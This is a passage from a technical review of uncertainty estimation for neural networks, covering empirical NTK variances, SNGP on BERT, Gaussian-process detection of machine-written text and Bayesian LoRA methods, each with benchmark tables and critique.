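| CIFAR-10 | All layers | 0.906 | 0.896 | 7.6 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 0.922 | 0.896 | 34 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.920 | 0.909 | 48 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | All layers | 0.770 | 0.792 | 7.4 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | Last layer | 0.826 | 0.838 | 33 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.797 | 47 hours |
| ImageNet | All layers | 0.813 | 0.796 | 22 hours |
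| ImageNet | Last layer | 0.811 | 0.773 | 11 hours |

Monte Carlo dropout came close on CIFAR-10, with 0.907 and 0.887 in about a minute. Over eight combinations of network and dataset, using only the last layer took 58% less time and 57% less memory on average. A fine-tuned GPT-2 language model showed a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the last layer is sufficient, and suggest that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

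The results support this for detecting a network's own mistakes, where the last layer did better in five of the eight combinations. They are less clear for unfamiliar images, where the digit example suggests there should be a difference. Across two uncertainty scores, the all-layer kernel did better on these images in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6%. Most of the differences are small, however, and a standard deviation estimated from ten samples has a relative error of about 24%.

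The last-layer variances in these tests depend partly on how long the copies trained, which is another reason for caution. As with a kernel sampled from too few random features, the last-layer variance without label noise should be zero when examples outnumber features, unless some features are redundant. Trained features are nearly redundant because there are many directions in which they hardly vary. Gradient descent makes almost no progress in those directions before it stops, so the copies keep their random noise there.

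### Choosing training data for atomic forces

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a set of atoms from their positions, and the forces on the atoms from the slope of the energy. The training labels come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so labeling only the most informative arrangements of atoms saves computation. *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) chooses these arrangements by their variance under the empirical NTK of a single trained network. It computes the variance from the gradients of the predicted energy, which it sketches to shorter vectors.

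Suppose that the variance at x is U(x), the covariance between x and another arrangement x′ is c(x, x′), and the noise variance is λ. Adding x′ to the training set changes the variance at x to

U(x) − c(x, x′)²/(λ + U(x′))

This calculation lowered the variance from 1 to 0.26 in the example with one training point. It does not use the label of x′, so the method can pick an arrangement, update all the variances and pick the next without computing a label or retraining the network in between. Scoring all the candidates once and taking the top 50 would select many near-duplicates, because neighbouring snapshots of a moving molecule are alike.

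Ananth and Yue first tested the empirical NTK variances on held-out snapshots of small molecules. The variances had a rank correlation of 0.68 with force error, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.46 for a method that samples weights along the training path, and 0.35 for dropout. The empirical NTK and the ensemble did equally well once uncertain cases were discarded. Dropout had the lowest calibration error after rescaling but ranked the snapshots poorly.

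The training set then grew from 50 labelled arrangements to 1,000, in steps of 50. On Transition-1X, a collection of molecules in the middle of chemical reactions, the method reached a force error of about 4 kcal/mol/Å with 450 labels, while the ensemble needed nearly 1,000. With 1,000 labels, the errors were about 1.2 for the full method, 3 for the same variances without updates inside each batch, and 4 for the ensemble. The updates therefore contributed more of the gain than the better ranking did.

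Varying the sketch length from 128 to 2,048 numbers made no clear difference. In a timing run, the whole procedure took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble.

An ensemble of three is a weak reference because a standard deviation estimated from three samples has a relative error of about 50%. Ananth and Yue tested only isolated molecules and did not compare against methods that select directly for diversity. The gradients of the energy are only indirectly related to errors in the forces.

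### A test with a known answer in particle physics

Physicists infer the distribution of a proton's momentum among its quarks from scattering experiments that measure only weighted averages of it. Many distributions fit the data, so the error bars matter as much as the best fit. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) compared several methods on a simple version of this problem, with one unknown function and 248 measurements. They generated the measurements from a known function, with noise as correlated as in the real experiment, so they could check the error bars against the truth.

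Elmer and colleagues linearised a network with three hidden layers of 32 units before training, after 100 passes through the data, and after 5,000 passes. They then conditioned each linear model on the same measurements. A Gaussian process can be conditioned on them directly because weighted averages of jointly Gaussian values are Gaussian.

Their measure is the *normalised bias*, the typical distance between the mean prediction and the truth in units of the predicted standard deviation, taking correlations into account. It should be close to 1, and larger values mean that the error bars are too narrow. The last column shows how much it would be expected to vary by chance for a method with correct error bars.

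| Method | Normalised bias | Expected variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Networks from different random starts, same data | 2.84 | 0.21 |
| Networks trained on data with fresh noise added | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Empirical NTK before training | 9.51 | 0.35 |
| Empirical NTK after training | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The kernel of the untrained network gave error bars almost ten times too narrow, while the trained network's were slightly too wide. Most of the improvement in the mean came within the first 100 passes. These results support linearising a network after training rather than before, but they do not test the infinite-width kernel, because a random network with 32 units per layer is far from the limit. Elmer and colleagues also kept the variance τ² of the weights at 1 but fitted the scale of the other kernels to the data, so a badly chosen scale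 may explain part of the failure.

The ensemble in the second row had error bars almost three times too narrow because every member was trained on the same noisy measurements. The spread between networks with different random starts does not include the uncertainty due to measurement noise, which enters the Gaussian process formula through s².

Outside the range of the measurements, the error bars depended mostly on an assumption about how the function behaves at its ends. The Gaussian processes with this assumption had error bars that shrank to zero there and missed the truth. As a check, the group inserted each reconstruction into predictions for another experiment that partly covers this range. The untrained kernel worsened the fit by five standard deviations, while the other methods worsened it by less than one. The check is not very sensitive because the inferred function contributes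 little to those predictions.

All these results come from one simulated dataset, and the normalised bias examined only 4 to 19 independent directions, depending on the method.

### One solution among many

A linear model describes only the networks close to one trained solution, whereas a deep ensemble contains several solutions, which may rely on different features. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles can reach different peaks of the posterior.

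If each digit shape appeared only in its own ink during training, one network may learn to classify by shape and another by ink. Given a familiar shape in the wrong ink, the first predicts +1 and the second −1. The linear model around the first network still predicts +1, with a standard deviation of 1.6τ. With τ = 1 the error bar includes −1, but a τ this large cannot be justified using validation digits in the usual inks, because the variance at those digits is zero for every τ. If the linear model uses only the last layer's gradients, the variance at the digit in the wrong ink is also zero.

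The real network may behave worse than its linear approximation further from the trained weights. Immer and colleagues tested this on a classifier with two weights, for which they could draw 100,000 samples from the true posterior. The Gaussian approximation extended into regions where the true posterior had almost no probability. The original network made very wrong predictions with weights from those regions, whereas the linear model's predictions closely resembled those of the true posterior.

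The second reply is that, in the ResNet50 tests, linear copies of one network distinguished right from wrong predictions about as well as ten separately trained networks, although Wilson and colleagues still rate the ensembles as the strongest method overall. The tests are weaker evidence about data that differ sharply from the training set, where different solutions should disagree most, because the unfamiliar images were mostly other standard photographs.

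One could linearise every member of an ensemble to combine the spread around each solution with the disagreement between solutions. This would take at least as much training as the ensemble itself. A smaller limitation is that the variance from one network depends on its random initialisation. Elmer and colleagues used a single network and left this variation out of their error bars.

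## 2020 to 2026: Gaussian process output layers for text models

Kernels built directly for text have to compare documents of unequal length position by position, and the kernel for a text CNN has no formula. A pre-trained encoder avoids both problems. It is a network that has learned from large amounts of text to turn any passage into a fixed-length list of numbers. The standard version of BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, produces 768 numbers. The squared exponential kernel works on these vectors as it does on any other data. Comparing the 98 million pairs among the 14,000 training documents of 20 Newsgroups takes about 75 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in well under a second.

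The encoder now has to account for length and word order. If it maps "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" to nearly the same vector, a kernel applied to those vectors can't reliably distinguish them.

### Why distance from the training data matters

Adlam and colleagues had put a Gaussian process on the frozen features of an image network. In the same year, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They trained the network and the Gaussian process together, on both images and text.

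One of their examples is a chatbot for weather questions. Its users can type anything, and a question about cooking may get a confident answer because it lies far from every boundary between classes, even though it resembles nothing in the training set.

Liu and colleagues derive what a model should do instead. Suppose that the model's predictions are sound for inputs like the training data, and that nothing is known about the labels of other inputs. If q is the probability that an input belongs to the familiar kind, the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score gives each of the K classes the probability

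q × (learned probability) + (1 − q)/K

With 150 classes, a learned probability of 0.9 and q = 0.5, this comes to 0.45. The model therefore needs some measure of q, and distance from the training data is a natural one. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel provides this measure because its variance rises to its prior value as the input moves away from the data. This helps only if distances between feature vectors reflect real differences between inputs, so SNGP changes the hidden layers as well as the output layer.

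### Limiting how far layers distort distances

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which map an input x to x + g(x), where g is learned. If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a, with a below 1, then the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a, so it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With a = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. With a = 0.95, they can shrink it by a factor of about 10¹³, which in practice merges the two points.

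SNGP enforces the limit by capping each weight matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates the norm and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen cap c. For example, with a cap of 0.95, it would halve every entry of a matrix with norm 1.9.

Liu and colleagues departed from the theory in both their image and text experiments. For the convolutional image network, they needed a cap of 6 to preserve accuracy, far above the 1 that the theorem requires. For BERT they used 0.95, but only on one dense layer that processes the final vector. They left the transformer layers uncapped because they found that pre-training already preserves distances well and that more constraints could do harm. The capped layer has no skip connection, so the cap limits how much the layer stretches distances but does not stop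 it from mapping different texts to the same point. The theorem therefore cannot explain the results on text.

### Random features and a variance from one pass

The exact kernel would require an n-by-n matrix, recomputed whenever the encoder changes. SNGP replaces it with D random features of the encoder's output h(x):

φⱼ(x) = √(2/D) cos(wⱼ·h(x) + bⱼ)

The entries of wⱼ are standard Gaussian variables, bⱼ is uniform between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed after the initial draw. The dot product of two inputs' features is the average over the D draws of

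2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The second term averages to zero because b is uniform. The first averages to exp(−½|h − h′|²), the squared exponential kernel. For two distant inputs, 1,024 features give a value within about 0.03 of the correct value of zero. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features for images and list 2,048 for BERT.

The score for each class is a weighted sum of these features, and ordinary gradient descent learns the weights along with the encoder. The Laplace approximation then supplies the variance. For each class, the inverse covariance of the output weights is

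C⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives this class for training example i. The variance of the score at a new input is φ(x)ᵀCφ(x). The matrix has D rows however many training examples there are, and one pass through the data at the end of training is enough to build it.

Suppose 150 training sentences all have the same feature vector, with squared length 1, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 for its class. The sum contributes 150 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 13.5 in that direction, so a new sentence with the same features has variance 1/(1 + 13.5) ≈ 0.07. A sentence whose features are orthogonal to those of every training sentence keeps the prior variance of 1.

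A prediction needs only one pass through the network, which yields a mean and a variance for each score. Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of scores from Gaussians with these means and variances, applied the softmax to each set and averaged the results. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes a later default that rescales the scores according to their variance instead of drawing samples.

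### Out-of-scope requests

The text experiment used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, with 150 training sentences for each of 150 services and 1,500 requests that belong to none of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the in-scope requests only and measured how well its uncertainty separated them from the out-of-scope ones. The table reports this separation as AUROC. It combines their timings with the scores from an extended version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). Dropout used ten passes, and the ensemble used ten networks.

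| Method | Accuracy on in-scope requests | Calibration error | AUROC | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Cap only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84.5 |

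SNGP performed about as well as the ensemble with a fifth of the prediction time and a tenth of the training time. Its lead in AUROC was smaller than the reported variation of 0.01 between runs, and the ensemble was more accurate. An ensemble of SNGP models did slightly better than either a single SNGP model or the original ensemble, with a calibration error of 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.973. The review calls SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it does not capture the disagreement between separately trained networks.

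The comparison omits temperature scaling, which would probably have improved the calibration of ordinary BERT, and covers only one English dataset. Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), compared many uncertainty methods on text classification in Danish, English and Finnish, including the effect of scarce training data.

### Detecting machine-written text

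SNGP needs enough labelled text to fine-tune an encoder. With a few dozen documents, it is more practical to leave the feature extractors alone and fit small Gaussian processes on top. Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, do this to distinguish human writing from the output of language models. People who want to evade a detector can paraphrase or edit the machine's text, but an edit that changes one kind of feature may leave others intact. Khan and Andrews therefore use three separate sets of features:

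- Style: the distances from a document's style vector to the average human and average machine document, measured in two ways, which gives four numbers.
- Probability: two scores that measure how predictable the text is to a language model.
- Structure: eight simple statistics, such as the numbers of words and sentences.

The style vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the distances between them vary little. Reducing each vector to four numbers avoids this problem.

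One Gaussian process classifier per set then produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for a hidden score, and the probability that a machine wrote the text is

p = F(μ/√(1 + σ²))

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With a mean of 2, the probability is 0.98 if the variance is zero, 0.84 if it is 3 and 0.58 if it is 99. A larger variance moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so the variance changes the confidence of each classifier and not its verdict. A logistic regression, fitted on separate documents, combines the three probabilities into one.

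Khan and Andrews used 32 human and 32 machine documents per setting, half for the Gaussian processes and half for the regression. They tested on kinds of attack absent from the training documents. The next table compares their method with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on the same documents. The detection score counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

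| Test | Process: detection | Process: calibration error | Process: Brier score | RoBERTa: detection | RoBERTa: calibration error | RoBERTa: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text continued by a machine | 0.612 | 0.080 | 0.161 | 0.539 | 0.117 | 0.231 |
| Human text polished by a machine | 0.610 | 0.096 | 0.177 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.214 |
| News, 11 attacks | 0.930 | 0.235 | 0.052 | 0.925 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
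| Reddit, 11 attacks | 0.775 | 0.243 | 0.088 | 0.711 | 0.216 | 0.091 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.804 | 0.137 | 0.086 | 0.635 | 0.188 | 0.161 |
| Perturbed text | 0.758 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.603 | 0.104 | 0.176 |

The Gaussian processes beat nine other detectors on detection score in five of these six tests and had the best or equal best Brier score in all six. On one benchmark, combining all three feature sets raised the detection score to 0.88, from between 0.66 and 0.77 with a single set.

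The detector's calibration error was the lowest of the ten methods in only one test, and RoBERTa's was lower in four, although Khan and Andrews call the detector's probabilities calibrated. The errors on news seem to come from underconfidence. A detector that was always right but only 77% confident would have a calibration error of 0.23 and a Brier score of 0.053, almost exactly the figures in the table. With 16 training documents per class, the predictive variances are large, and they pull the probabilities towards one half even when the classifications are correct. The penalty on the regression's weights has the same effect. Calibration improved as Khan and Andrews added training documents.

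Ranking documents by uncertainty was more useful. When the detector abstained on the most uncertain documents, its detection score on the rest rose steadily, while the scores of several other detectors fell.

### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models have billions of weights, so people usually adapt them with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, which is few enough to make a distribution over the learned weights practical.

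*Laplace-LoRA*, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the linearised Laplace approximation to the LoRA matrices A and B. Its variance is that of a Gaussian process with the empirical tangent kernel, restricted to the adapter's gradients. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the first uncertainty method for LoRA layers. The exact matrix of second derivatives is too large even for the adapter, so Laplace-LoRA approximates it, as is usual, using first derivatives and a separate block for each layer (*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Each prediction still requires gradients as well as a forward pass. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) turns the resulting Gaussian over scores into probabilities by sampling from it with all the covariances between classes, citing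 earlier tests in which this worked better than closed-form approximations.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Laplace-LoRA with eight alternatives on the Qwen3 language models. They trained each adapter for 5,000 steps with four random seeds. The table shows results for two of the smaller models on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,119 training questions on school science, each with four answer choices. BLoB, a variational method, learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning.

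| Method | 0.6 billion weights: accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | 1.7 billion weights: accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.96 | 78.0% | 0.200 | 1.97 |
| Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.06 | 78.0% | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60.8% | 0.348 | 3.88 | 77.8% | 0.200 | 1.96 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.53 | 78.9% | 0.147 | 1.42 |
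| Laplace-LoRA | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.03 | 77.1% | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.90 | 79.1% | 0.072 | 0.63 |

Giving every answer a probability of 25% would yield a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, so plain LoRA and the ensemble did worse than uniform guessing on this measure. Laplace-LoRA corrected most of this problem, but so did temperature scaling.

Laplace-LoRA was also erratic. On an easier set of science questions, the larger model was 90% accurate but had a calibration error of 0.159, nearly twice that of plain LoRA. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of this error, since confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the correction must have left the model underconfident on many questions.

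Laplace-LoRA's main practical drawback was that it needed far more memory than any other method, and the gap widened with model size. It was slower than plain LoRA but did not need the ten passes per question that the sampling methods did. For all methods, a training run typically took 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU, although an ensemble needs ten times that.

On another task, with training sets of 160 to about 10,000 examples, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than plain LoRA when data were scarce, and the methods' results converged as the training set grew. When the models chose which examples to label next, starting from ten, Laplace-LoRA did worse than the other Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues suspect its curvature estimate is poor with so few examples. They recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. Some of them also developed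 ScalaBL, one of the rival methods they rate most highly.

Their results make large reported gains over plain LoRA easier to interpret. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts a distribution on A and B using the structure of a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises a large dataset by a few points. The method takes about 1.2 times as long to train as LoRA, adds 0.42 million parameters, and is reported to reduce calibration error by up to 84%. In the table above, temperature scaling alone reduces it by 77% for the smaller model. There is less to gain when the starting model is already well calibrated. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025), a Laplace approximation on the output layer of a LoRA-tuned BERT had only a modest effect on common-sense questions.

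### When the encoder merges unlike texts

A Gaussian process on top of an encoder measures distance between feature vectors, so its variance cannot reflect differences that the encoder has discarded. Suppose an unfamiliar text lies 3 units from the only training text. Under a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale, their covariance is 0.01, and the unfamiliar text keeps almost all its prior variance. If the encoder shrinks the distance to 0.3, the covariance is 0.96, and a noise-free label leaves only 9% of the variance. The formula is still applied correctly, but the variance is low because the encoder has made the unfamiliar text resemble the training text.

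Researchers call this *feature collapse*, and ordinary training encourages it. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) proves that, in a simple language task where several words play the same role, a network given enough data learns identical features for those words. When some words are much more common than others, as in real language, collapse requires a normalising layer such as LayerNorm, which transformers have. Collapse went together with good generalisation, so removing it entirely would probably make the classifier worse. The theorem covers only words that occur in training, so it does not address unfamiliar texts that the network maps near familiar ones.

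No one seems to have directly measured how often this merging happens in text encoders. The closest evidence is the CLINC comparison. With a Gaussian process layer on BERT but no cap, the out-of-scope request got a lower uncertainty than the in-scope one in about 6% of random pairs. With the cap, the figure was 3%. Some of those pairs probably involve in-scope requests that really were doubtful, so neither figure is the rate of merging.

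The rate of wrong rankings depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. The 2022 paper also trained a network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. The Gaussian process layer alone ranked about 35% of pairs wrongly, compared with 33% for SNGP, 33% for an ensemble and 50% for random guessing. The network trained on CIFAR-10 images ranked about 4% of pairs wrongly against house numbers, with or without the cap.

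In an easier test, Khan and Andrews fitted the style process to English news and applied it to Arabic news, and the variances rose sharply. But their four distances can also fail to distinguish unlike documents, since two very different styles may be equally far from the average human text and the average machine text.

Using more than the last layer should help, because texts that are close together in the last layer may still differ in earlier ones. It usually helped a little in the ResNet50 image tests. Laplace-LoRA may have the same advantage, since it uses gradients from adapters throughout the network. Samplawski and colleagues tested it on radiology images with heavy added noise, where plain LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers. Laplace-LoRA was much less confident in its wrong answers, but temperature scaling, which uses no layer's features, was competitive there too.
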